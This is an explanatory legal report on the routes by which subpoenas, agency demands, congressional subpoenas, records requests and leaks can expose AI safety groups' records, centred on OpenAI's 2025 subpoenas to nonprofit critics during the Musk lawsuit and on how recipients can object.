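# Subpoenas, records requests and leaked emails as legal exposure for AI safety groups

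## How can outsiders obtain an AI safety group's private records?

AI safety groups are nonprofits, independent evaluators and university teams that study or campaign about serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They publish research, test AI models for dangerous abilities, brief journalists and lobby for new laws, which regularly brings them into conflict with large companies and politicians. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised it. In 2026 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Climate scientists had similar trouble earlier, most famously in the 2009 "Climategate" affair, when someone stole emails from a British university and put them online.

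An AI safety group's files can hurt people outside it. Donors may have given on the understanding that they would stay anonymous. Drafts contain claims that the writers later dropped. Employees of AI companies sometimes talk to these groups in confidence, and evaluators hold non-public information that the companies gave them for testing. Groups that sponsor bills usually write to legislators' staff a good deal, and a California State Assembly analysis lists Encode Justice and Secure AI Project among the sponsors of a bill on the most capable AI models. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, complained that OpenAI had in practice asked him to name everyone with whom his group had discussed the company's restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff,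 former employees and ordinary citizens.

Outsiders have five routes to files like these.

### A subpoena in someone else's lawsuit

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. Litigants and government investigators use subpoenas, as Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer* (2025) explains. A person or group subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit is called a nonparty.

A party to a federal civil lawsuit doesn't need a judge's approval to subpoena files from an AI safety group outside the case. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the court's clerk must give a signed blank subpoena to any party who asks, and the party's attorney can also sign one. The documents must be relevant to the case, and the issuer must notify the other parties and take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense, but no one checks that these requirements are met unless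 someone complains.

The cheap way to contest a subpoena is to send the issuing lawyer a written objection within 14 days of being served, or by the compliance date if that comes sooner. The recipient can then wait until the issuer files a motion to compel, which asks a court to order compliance. This shifts the burden of going to court onto the issuer, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*. An objection works only for documents, so someone who wants to avoid testifying has to file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The federal court for the district where the recipient must comply normally decides both kinds of motion, and it must quash or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

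The recipient of a subpoena initially pays for its own search and lawyer. If it objects and the court then orders production, the order must protect a nonparty from "significant expense". Courts disagree about what counts. According to material on the rule from the U.S. Courts, many include the labour of gathering and reviewing documents, and sometimes lawyers' fees for checking them for privilege.

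Former Twitter employees who were suing the company and Elon Musk subpoenaed six people who had advised Musk on the takeover. The six asked the court to quash the subpoenas in September 2024. In March 2026, Hughes (2026), in *Arnold v. X Corp*, did so because the employees had not first tried to get the material from Twitter, but left them free to narrow their requests and try again. An AI safety group could use the same argument for emails it had exchanged with one of the litigants. The argument would not help with emails to a journalist, since neither side in the lawsuit would have a copy.

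### A demand from an agency or an attorney general

A civil investigative demand is an order for documents or testimony that a government agency issues during an investigation, before any lawsuit. The FTC can issue one under *§ 57b–1* of the U.S. Code's title on commerce and trade if it has "reason to believe" that a person may have material relevant to unfair or deceptive business practices, or to antitrust violations. The recipient need not be a suspect, so a group that has only tested a company's product could receive one. The definition of "person" covers individuals, associations and anyone acting under the authority of state law, which plausibly includes a professor at a state university.

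The demand must state the conduct under investigation and describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them, but it can still cover a great deal. When the FTC investigated Media Matters, a nonprofit that tracks misinformation, it requested all of the group's analyses or studies of social-media advertising and digital advertising platforms, the data sets and code needed to replicate them, and its regular financial statements and budgets, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). A similar demand to an AI evaluator would cover most of its records. Media Matters sued, alleging retaliation for its speech, and the agency withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

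A recipient who objects under the statute must first petition the FTC to modify or withdraw the demand, within 20 days or by the compliance date, whichever is sooner. Meanwhile, it must comply with any part it does not contest. If the FTC denies the petition and the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court for an order. The recipient is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. The statute provides fees and mileage for witnesses but does not reimburse the cost of finding and copying documents, so the recipient pays it.

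State attorneys general have comparable powers under their own states' laws. In April 2026 the Supreme Court made their subpoenas for donor information easier to fight. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of donors to First Choice, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. The justices held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured the group because it would deter donors, so the group could sue without waiting for a court to enforce it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, expect recipients to use the ruling as leverage when negotiating a subpoena's scope. The ruling lets a group challenge such a subpoena in federal court but does not decide whether the subpoena is lawful.

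### A congressional subpoena

Any member of Congress can ask a group for documents by letter, and the group can legally ignore the request, but a committee subpoena is compulsory. Every standing committee of the House and Senate can issue one, according to *The Power to Investigate* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to committee rules in the Congress that sits until January 2027. House committee chairs can typically issue a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs generally need either the consent of the committee's senior minority member or a majority vote.

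The committee needs a valid legislative purpose, but in practice this requirement hardly limits it. Valid purposes include overseeing the government and informing the public, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers had seen no successful challenge on this ground "in nearly a century and a half".

In most circumstances, a group that receives a congressional subpoena cannot ask a court to quash it in advance. To challenge it, the group has to refuse to comply and wait to see what Congress does. Garvey (2021), a congressional researcher, told a House subcommittee that Congress mainly uses two methods to enforce a subpoena. One chamber can certify the refusal to the executive branch, which then controls any prosecution for criminal contempt, or Congress can ask a court in a civil suit to declare that the recipient must comply. A judge may therefore see the subpoena only after the recipient has risked a criminal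 charge. But if the committee subpoenas someone else who holds the group's records, such as its bank, the group can sue to stop the bank from complying.

The recipient pays its own costs. It may also have to answer questions at a televised hearing, which costs something of a different sort.

### A records request

A records request is a demand, under an open-records or freedom-of-information law, for documents that a public body holds. Anyone can make one by describing the records, without a lawsuit, suspicion of wrongdoing or a committee vote. The public body must release the records unless they fall under an exemption, a category it may withhold.

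State universities are public bodies. UC Davis, part of the University of California, tells its faculty that their emails, text messages and laboratory notebooks may all be public records, and that using a personal email account for university business is unlikely to change this. Purely personal messages are not covered. In California, the university must respond within ten days. A requester who disputes an exemption can sue the university, and a court decides; the professor is not a party. The university pays for the search and review, and the requester pays for copies. UC Berkeley quoted 20 cents a page in the correspondence behind MuckRock's *Food Evolution Emails* (2017).

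Public records laws do not normally cover a private nonprofit, because the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and state laws apply to state and local ones. Federal money does not by itself change that. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that data from a privately run organisation with federal grants are not "agency records" if no agency has ever obtained them. Current grant regulations follow the same rule in eCFR's *Restrictions on public access to records*, but eCFR's *Intangible property* contains a narrow exception. If the government used published, federally funded findings to develop a legally binding action, an agency that receives a request can require the grantee to supply the underlying research data. Drafts, peer reviews and messages to colleagues do not count as research data.

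The nonprofit loses this protection for anything it sends to the government. An email to an official leaves a second copy in a public body's files, and under the Justice Department's *FOIA Update*, a record in an agency's possession is presumed to be an agency record even if a private organisation also has a copy. Journalists often request such records. Reporters in Texas asked Governor Greg Abbott's office for his correspondence with Elon Musk's companies and eventually received about 1,400 pages, as McGaughy (2025) describes in *Gov. Greg Abbott Was Ordered to Release Some of His Emails*. Officials had blacked out all but about 200 of them, so these requests don't always reveal much.

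### Theft or leak

The last route requires no legal power. A hacker breaks into a mailbox, or an employee, former board member or recipient passes a message on. This can expose any group, including a private nonprofit, and can reveal material protected from the other routes, such as a lawyer's advice. Nobody has to justify the disclosure, and no judge weighs the harm before publication. Afterwards the group can go to the police, or sue if it can identify who was responsible, but it still has to pay for repairs and explain what the messages meant.

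The table sets the five routes next to one another.

| Route | Who can use it | Whom it reaches | What the user must show first | Who decides a dispute | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena in a lawsuit | Any party to the suit | Almost anyone in the US | Nothing to a judge, though the material must be relevant | A court | The recipient at first; a court can shift costs to the issuer |
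| Agency demand or attorney general's subpoena | The FTC, some other agencies, state attorneys general | Individuals and organisations, suspects or not | For the FTC, "reason to believe" the recipient has relevant material | For the FTC, the agency first and then a court | The recipient |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee; in the House, often its chair alone | Almost anyone in the US | A legislative purpose, which courts read broadly | Usually no court until Congress tries to enforce it | The recipient |
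| Records request | Anyone | Public bodies, including state universities | Nothing beyond a description of the records | The public body first, then a court | The public body, apart from copying fees |
| Theft or leak | A hacker or anyone with access | Anyone | Nothing | Nobody beforehand | The victim |

### One email on five routes

Suppose a professor at UC Davis emails the policy director of a private AI safety nonprofit and a California state senator. She comments on a draft AI bill and adds that one company's public claims about its model's safety look false to her. The university, the nonprofit and the senator's office now each have a copy of the email.

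Suppose an investor sues the company over those safety claims. Once the case reaches discovery, the stage when both sides gather evidence, the company's lawyers can subpoena the nonprofit without asking a judge. The argument that won in Hughes's court does not help here, because neither the investor nor the company ever received the email. The nonprofit can still object within 14 days, for instance on grounds of relevance or burden, and make the company go to court. But the email is about the claims at issue, so a relevance objection would probably fail.

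The FTC could obtain the email even more easily if it were investigating whether the same claims deceived customers, because the statute requires little more than that the nonprofit hold a document relevant to a possibly deceptive practice. A House committee chair interested in who lobbies for AI laws could also demand the email, and the nonprofit could not challenge the demand in court before deciding whether to comply.

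A records request gets a different answer at each of the three addresses. The nonprofit can ignore it. The senator's office can refuse, because California has a separate law for its legislature. Its text, on FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* page, exempts correspondence to and from individual members as well as communications from private citizens. Lopez (2024), in *Legislative Open Records Act Request*, gave those two exemptions when, as the State Assembly's chief administrative officer, she turned down a request for members' emails. (Other states differ. Connecticut's legislature is subject to the state's freedom-of-information law, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Legislative bodies*.)

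The requester has a real chance of getting the email from the university. UC Davis tells faculty that communications with third parties outside their research and scholarly work are likely to be public records, and an email to a senator about a bill seems to fit that description. California has no specific exemption for academic research, so the university would have to argue that on these facts the public interest in withholding the email "clearly outweighs" the interest in releasing it. It has won that argument before over researchers' emails about a study. Withholding an email that lobbies a legislator seems harder to justify, although the professor could reply that she was only explaining her research.

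The email could also leak from any of the three mailboxes. The senator's aide might forward it to a lobbyist for the company, who would then have it without a subpoena or records request. The professor might first learn of the leak from a reporter.

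## What did OpenAI demand from its nonprofit critics in 2025, and what came of it?

Between August and October 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued the subpoenas as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, though none of the seven was a party to that case. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to find out whether Musk or another rival was secretly behind the criticism. They also asked for material with no obvious link to Musk, such as complete donor lists and everything one group had written about a California AI bill.

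### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018, having donated $38 million by OpenAI's count, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, claiming that it had broken its founding promises. He dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court two months later. News came out in the autumn of 2024 that OpenAI might turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk asked for an emergency order to stop the change. The judge refused in March 2025, but the rest of the case went on.

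Many people with no connection to Musk also disliked OpenAI's plan to restructure. Critics feared it would weaken the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary and leave the charity with too small a share of a very valuable company. Several groups that OpenAI later subpoenaed had organised open letters and petitions about this.

In February 2025 Musk's lawyer offered OpenAI's board $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, on behalf of Musk's AI company, xAI, and a group of investors. The board turned the offer down, and in April OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI, alleging a campaign of harassment that included press attacks, lawsuits, a demand for internal records and the bid, which it called a sham (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI, one of the investors, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the bid's real aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

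Documents demanded by subpoena have to be relevant to the case, so the content of the counterclaims matters here. OpenAI's two claims, unfair competition and interference with its business relationships, both rested on the bid. It used the rest of the alleged campaign mainly to argue that Musk would do something similar again unless the court stopped him. In the 127 numbered paragraphs of its counterclaims, OpenAI never alleged that Musk had paid nonprofits or worked through them. The closest it came was a complaint that in 2023 he had backed a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4, supposedly so that his own company could catch up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about large-scale risks from AI, had organised the open letter calling for that moratorium, and Musk had been an early donor to the institute.

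On 12 August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk go ahead, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. By then OpenAI had begun subpoenaing nonprofits.

### Who received subpoenas

Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill that required large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In early August, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

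Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server (someone who delivers court papers for a living) from a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, tells this story and lists the other groups known to have received subpoenas by late October:

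- the Future of Life Institute, served on 2 October, whose president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal subpoena in August
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit
- Ekō, a campaigning group that ran a petition about OpenAI's nonprofit mission
- the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had pressed for independent oversight of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model.

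Encode had at least taken some part in Musk's case by filing an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider, that supported some of his arguments. The brief addressed whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest, a question raised by Musk's request for an emergency order. Gonzalez Rogers had denied that request five months before OpenAI subpoenaed Encode.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later helped write an open letter against its restructuring, pointed out that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed no such brief. He thought the recipients he knew of had all taken part in public campaigns about the restructuring. This fits the list well, although OpenAI did not subpoena every campaigner. The Tech Oversight Project, which published a long critical report called *The OpenAI Files* with the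 Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena.

### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted the list of nine document requests in October 2025, after Calvin had publicly complained about them. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is very hostile to OpenAI's conduct, reproduces them in full.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Calvin and Encode | Limited to Musk, other named parties or a bid for OpenAI? |
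|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything about a role for Musk in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Anything about coordination with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Anything about donations, grants, loans or investments from Musk or his companies, direct or indirect | Yes |
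| 5 | Records showing every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | No |
| 8 | Anything about Musk's involvement in an open letter that asked OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring | Yes |
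| 9 | Anything about Musk's February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Six of the nine requests stay fairly close to OpenAI's dispute with Musk, and Encode could have answered most of them by saying it had nothing to produce. Even thezvi thought the fourth was reasonably well scoped and could see why OpenAI wanted the eighth. The second and third, a little oddly, group the Future of Life Institute, itself a nonprofit, with Musk and Meta.

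The other three requests are harder to connect with the case. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so the sixth would have added only what its critics had written or heard about the company, including their drafts, strategy and conversations with people who had worked there. The seventh would have shown OpenAI how Encode was lobbying for SB 53, a bill the company was also trying to influence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of September, nearly two months after the subpoenas arrived.

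Calvin thought the subpoena sent to Encode's office, which asked about its funders and any contact with Musk, might have been defensible. He objected to the one that came to his house, which would have covered his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's requests varied by recipient. It asked Johnston and the Midas Project for all their funding sources and for everything about OpenAI's governance, possible changes to it, and potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Those requests did not mention SB 53. It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. It asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and requested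 everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance.

Johnston's group had based parts of *The OpenAI Files* on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company, and it held private information about people who had signed its open letter. If the group had complied fully, it would have given both to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI had some grounds for suspecting that its rivals were privately cooperating. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that, according to court filings, Musk had approached Zuckerberg, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, about helping to finance the takeover bid. OpenAI also said that some of the bid's backers were still unidentified. If Musk had also secretly paid for criticism of OpenAI, that could plausibly have been further evidence of the harassment the company alleged.

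Kwon set out OpenAI's position in two statements on X. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange for an AI safety organisation to side with Musk, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He argued that anyone who joins active litigation can expect a subpoena, that a subpoena is not an accusation, and that a group with no relevant documents can simply say so.

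Kwon extended the argument to groups that had filed nothing in court. Several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and he said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

Kwon said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to bring it into line with other standards. He described "all documents" as standard opening language, which lawyers on each side then narrow through objections and negotiation. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its normal vendor to serve the papers, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that the vendor had told OpenAI it phoned Calvin beforehand to agree a time.

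Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

A full donor list would have exposed every donor who had nothing to do with Musk, and OpenAI had not shown any evidence that he had funded the nonprofit through an intermediary. There is still a reasonable argument for asking about every donor. A rival who wanted to hide his involvement would give through an intermediary, and a small nonprofit might not know where that money had come from, so OpenAI could have used the list to check for itself. The fourth request, which was narrower, already covered any intermediaries the nonprofit did know about.

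Kwon's point about the word "all" is also partly fair, since lawyers do often start with broad requests and then bargain, but it applies less well to Encode. Calvin said that Encode sent a written objection and OpenAI never replied, so there was apparently no bargaining after that, whatever the lawyers had discussed earlier. Kwon said that the two sides' lawyers had civil and professional exchanges, and that Calvin's lawyer said in some cases that no documents existed and in others refused to respond.

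The disagreement about SB 53 partly depends on what counts as opposition. During the negotiations, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office urging California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Goldman reported in Fortune that Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from the bill's main requirements. Even if one calls the proposal harmonisation, it gave OpenAI a lobbying interest in Encode's messages apart from the Musk case.

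### The recipients' answers

Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin said publicly that Encode had never spoken to Musk and that Musk was not behind SB 53. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them.

Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked him about Musk's money, he would happily have answered "man I wish". The Midas Project's tax filing, which OpenAI could have looked up, showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year. Johnston suspected that the company wanted either to map out its opponents or to bury them in paperwork. At the time, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow OpenAI's restructuring.

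Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said its staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. She called the subpoena "clearly a fishing expedition" to find out the foundation's strategy. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, described the subpoenas there as "quite broad" and said the institute was sticking to its mission.

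Page made the most careful legal criticism. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to seek evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if it had a basis for its requests and tailored them to that purpose, but he didn't think it had done either. In his view, OpenAI's only ground for suspecting the groups was that they had called the restructuring bad for the public, and all the recipients he had listed had also criticised Musk. "There's no general legal right to know who funds one's critics," he wrote. He also noted that Encode had included funding information in its court brief. This may not fully answer Kwon, who was asking about all of Encode's funding, because such statements usually cover only who paid for the brief.

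James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' possible links to Musk were relevant to the lawsuit, since those links looked speculative. He said sweeping requests might be appropriate between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He compared the requests to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X, Musk's social media platform.

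Some of the criticism came from current and former OpenAI insiders. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so, but "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but argued that the company had plenty of public material to fight him with and would lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". Helen Toner, who left the board after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but complained of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

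OpenAI's leaders may not have planned to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving like this, suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests as routine instead of giving that explanation and apologising. This makes the explanation somewhat less convincing, though he may just have been standing by his lawyers after the fact.

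### The August 2025 order

While the nonprofits were deciding how to respond, Musk and OpenAI were fighting over each other's documents. In late August Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI already had documents from him and xAI about the bid, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to that phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers replied that their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years", as Malay Mail (2025) reported. If Musk's side had mostly discussed the bid out loud, as it said, OpenAI needed to question Musk and the other bidders under oath.

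A magistrate judge, who handles evidence disputes for the main judge, ruled for Musk by 29 August. OpenAI could get no further discovery for now on the bid or on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The court had earlier allowed some discovery on Musk's plans to acquire OpenAI, but changed its mind after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", according to the ruling, quoted by Field.

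Calvin took this as support, saying the judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its behaviour in discovery more broadly. That fairly describes the judge's tone, but neither Koenig nor Field reports a ruling on any subpoena to a nonprofit. The judge postponed one subject and left open whether OpenAI could ask an AI safety group for its donors or its emails about legislation. A dispute over Johnston's subpoena would normally have gone to a federal court in Oklahoma anyway.

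Recipients could still use the ruling to argue that OpenAI should not get from a third party what the judge had just told it to wait to get from Musk. For Encode, this argument would have covered the ninth request, about the bid, and probably the parts of the second and third that concerned Meta. It would not have helped much against the requests for donors, governance documents and messages about SB 53, so Encode would have needed other objections to those.

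The ruling didn't end the subpoenas either. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, about five weeks later.

### What OpenAI got

OpenAI seems to have received very little. Encode refused to produce anything. Field reports that, as of late October, Johnston had avoided providing everything OpenAI asked for, though he may have provided some of it. Kwon complained that "most of our questions still haven't been answered". Neither Field nor Goldman describes any group handing over its donor list or private messages, but neither accounts for what each of the seven eventually did.

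OpenAI could have answered Encode's objection with a motion to compel, but Calvin said the company went silent. On 10 October Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," which suggests that OpenAI had decided to let the matter drop. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2025), which lists its reports on the case from May to October 2025, includes no fight over a nonprofit's subpoena. The list might have missed a motion filed in another district, but a court fight between OpenAI and a three-person nonprofit would probably have made news on its own.

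The same list shows that Musk's side tried and failed 11 times to serve a subpoena in person on a technology executive who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief. Musk then got the magistrate judge's permission to send it by Federal Express. OpenAI did not push as hard with Encode. Its lawyers may have believed the denials, expected to lose, or decided that the bad publicity wasn't worth it. Critics would add that the subpoenas had already served their purpose by then, which is hard to prove either way.

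Neither the subpoenas nor the criticism of them stopped the restructuring. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit still in control and Microsoft holding 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

### Whether the trial settled the question of hidden funding

OpenAI had not given up its theory of a wider campaign. Three weeks before Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

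Evidence about the takeover bid nearly became a large part of the trial by accident. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 30 April, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid. The judge paused the trial to deal with the issue.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time. OpenAI won because he had sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). The verdict didn't require anyone to decide who paid for the criticism of OpenAI, so it neither confirms nor refutes the suspicion that led to the subpoenas. On its website,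 OpenAI still accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, whom it does not name there.

OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending after the trial. Musk answered them in August 2026, responding to 127 allegations and accusing OpenAI of inequitable conduct, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). The counterclaims OpenAI filed in April 2025 also had 127 paragraphs. If OpenAI has added nothing about nonprofits since then, its theory that Musk funded them has shaped its subpoenas and public statements but has never become a formal allegation. The magistrate judge only postponed discovery on the bid, so OpenAI may ask for that evidence again if the counterclaims go forward, possibly from outsiders too.

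Refusing also protected the nonprofits from a risk that had little to do with Musk, which was that their emails could be sought for use in other lawsuits. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in a separate copyright case against OpenAI let the plaintiffs obtain transcripts of testimony that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had given in the Musk case. If an AI safety group gives its emails to one company's lawyers, other litigants may later seek them too, although a court can put confidentiality limits on what they receive.

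### What it cost the nonprofits

The subpoenas were expensive for their recipients, even though OpenAI got little out of them. Grimmelmann pointed out that a group would run up equally large legal bills whether it searched its records and complied or went to court to resist. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Even a written objection like Encode's takes some outside help if a group has no lawyer of its own.

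Encode found a lawyer who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Encode was unusually well placed to cope because Calvin is a lawyer himself, but he still called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you".

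Johnston also found a lawyer, compared notes with other recipients, and learned that legal professionals considered the requests unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything. His longer-lasting problem was insurance. After the subpoenas arrived, he tried to buy legal cover, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, and he regarded that as another way of constraining speech. A subpoena can cause this problem whether or not it is lawful, and getting it quashed wouldn't necessarily solve it, since insurers consider the risk of further legal trouble.

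The episode also took up time and attention. Bell thought reporters were writing about subpoenas instead of the real story, what would happen to the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell his full story because he did not want coverage of the bill to become coverage of a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the subpoenas made people hold back lawful speech or work. Encode kept lobbying, and its bill became law. Johnston kept criticising OpenAI, but thought he might have given in if he had been "a bit more green". The people most likely to go quiet are probably those who never received a subpoena, such as an OpenAI employee deciding whether to speak to a watchdog, or a donor who has just learned that a company may ask for names and amounts. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried about this at the time, noting that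 SB 53 was a whistleblower bill and that current or former OpenAI employees had probably talked to Encode about it. No one has measured how many such people stayed silent afterwards, and doing so would be difficult.

### The FTX estate and the Center for AI Safety

An AI safety group had faced a demand about its funding before, for a more ordinary reason. In 2023 the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in 2022, sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, about money it had received from FTX.

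The people who run a bankrupt company's estate have to recover what they can for its creditors. US bankruptcy law lets them reclaim some payments the company made before it failed, which can include gifts to charity. They can also ask the bankruptcy court for permission to examine outsiders about the company's money before suing anyone. A charity that took such a gift may therefore have to explain how much it received, when, and what it did with the money, even if nobody accuses it of wrongdoing.

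FTX's estate had a much better reason to ask about funding than OpenAI did. The estate was tracing payments that had been made, while OpenAI was looking for payments that Encode and the others said did not exist. The Center for AI Safety could argue about how much detail the estate needed, but unlike Johnston, it could not deny having received the money.

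## On what grounds can a group refuse a subpoena from a company?

Encode answered OpenAI's subpoena with a written objection, and OpenAI never asked a court to overrule it. If OpenAI had, Encode could have argued that the requests had too little to do with Musk's lawsuit, that answering them would cost too much, or that the First Amendment protects a political group's private messages and donor list. Courts often hear the first two arguments. The third is less common, and judges disagree about how it applies when a company wants the documents and no government is involved.

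### Service, objection and the court that decides

Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to the lawsuit can serve a subpoena. Many courts require the server to deliver the papers in person, though a judge can allow another method, as one did when Musk's lawyers used Federal Express. Someone who received a subpoena only by email, as Johnston did, can object on that ground, but this mostly just delays the process, since the company can serve the subpoena again properly.

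The 14-day deadline for a written objection is important because a group that objects late will often lose its objections. A federal court in New Jersey also held in 2004 that a nonparty that objected late could not recover the legal fees it spent on responding, according to U.S. Courts material on the subpoena rule. *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a guide from the law firm Potter Anderson, cites a case in which a court could not punish a nonparty for withholding documents because the nonparty had objected on time.

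The group can answer some requests and refuse others, and its objection should give reasons for each refusal. If it withholds documents as privileged, Rule 45 requires it to say so and to describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. Lawyers usually do this with a privilege log, which lists the date, author, recipients and general subject of each document.

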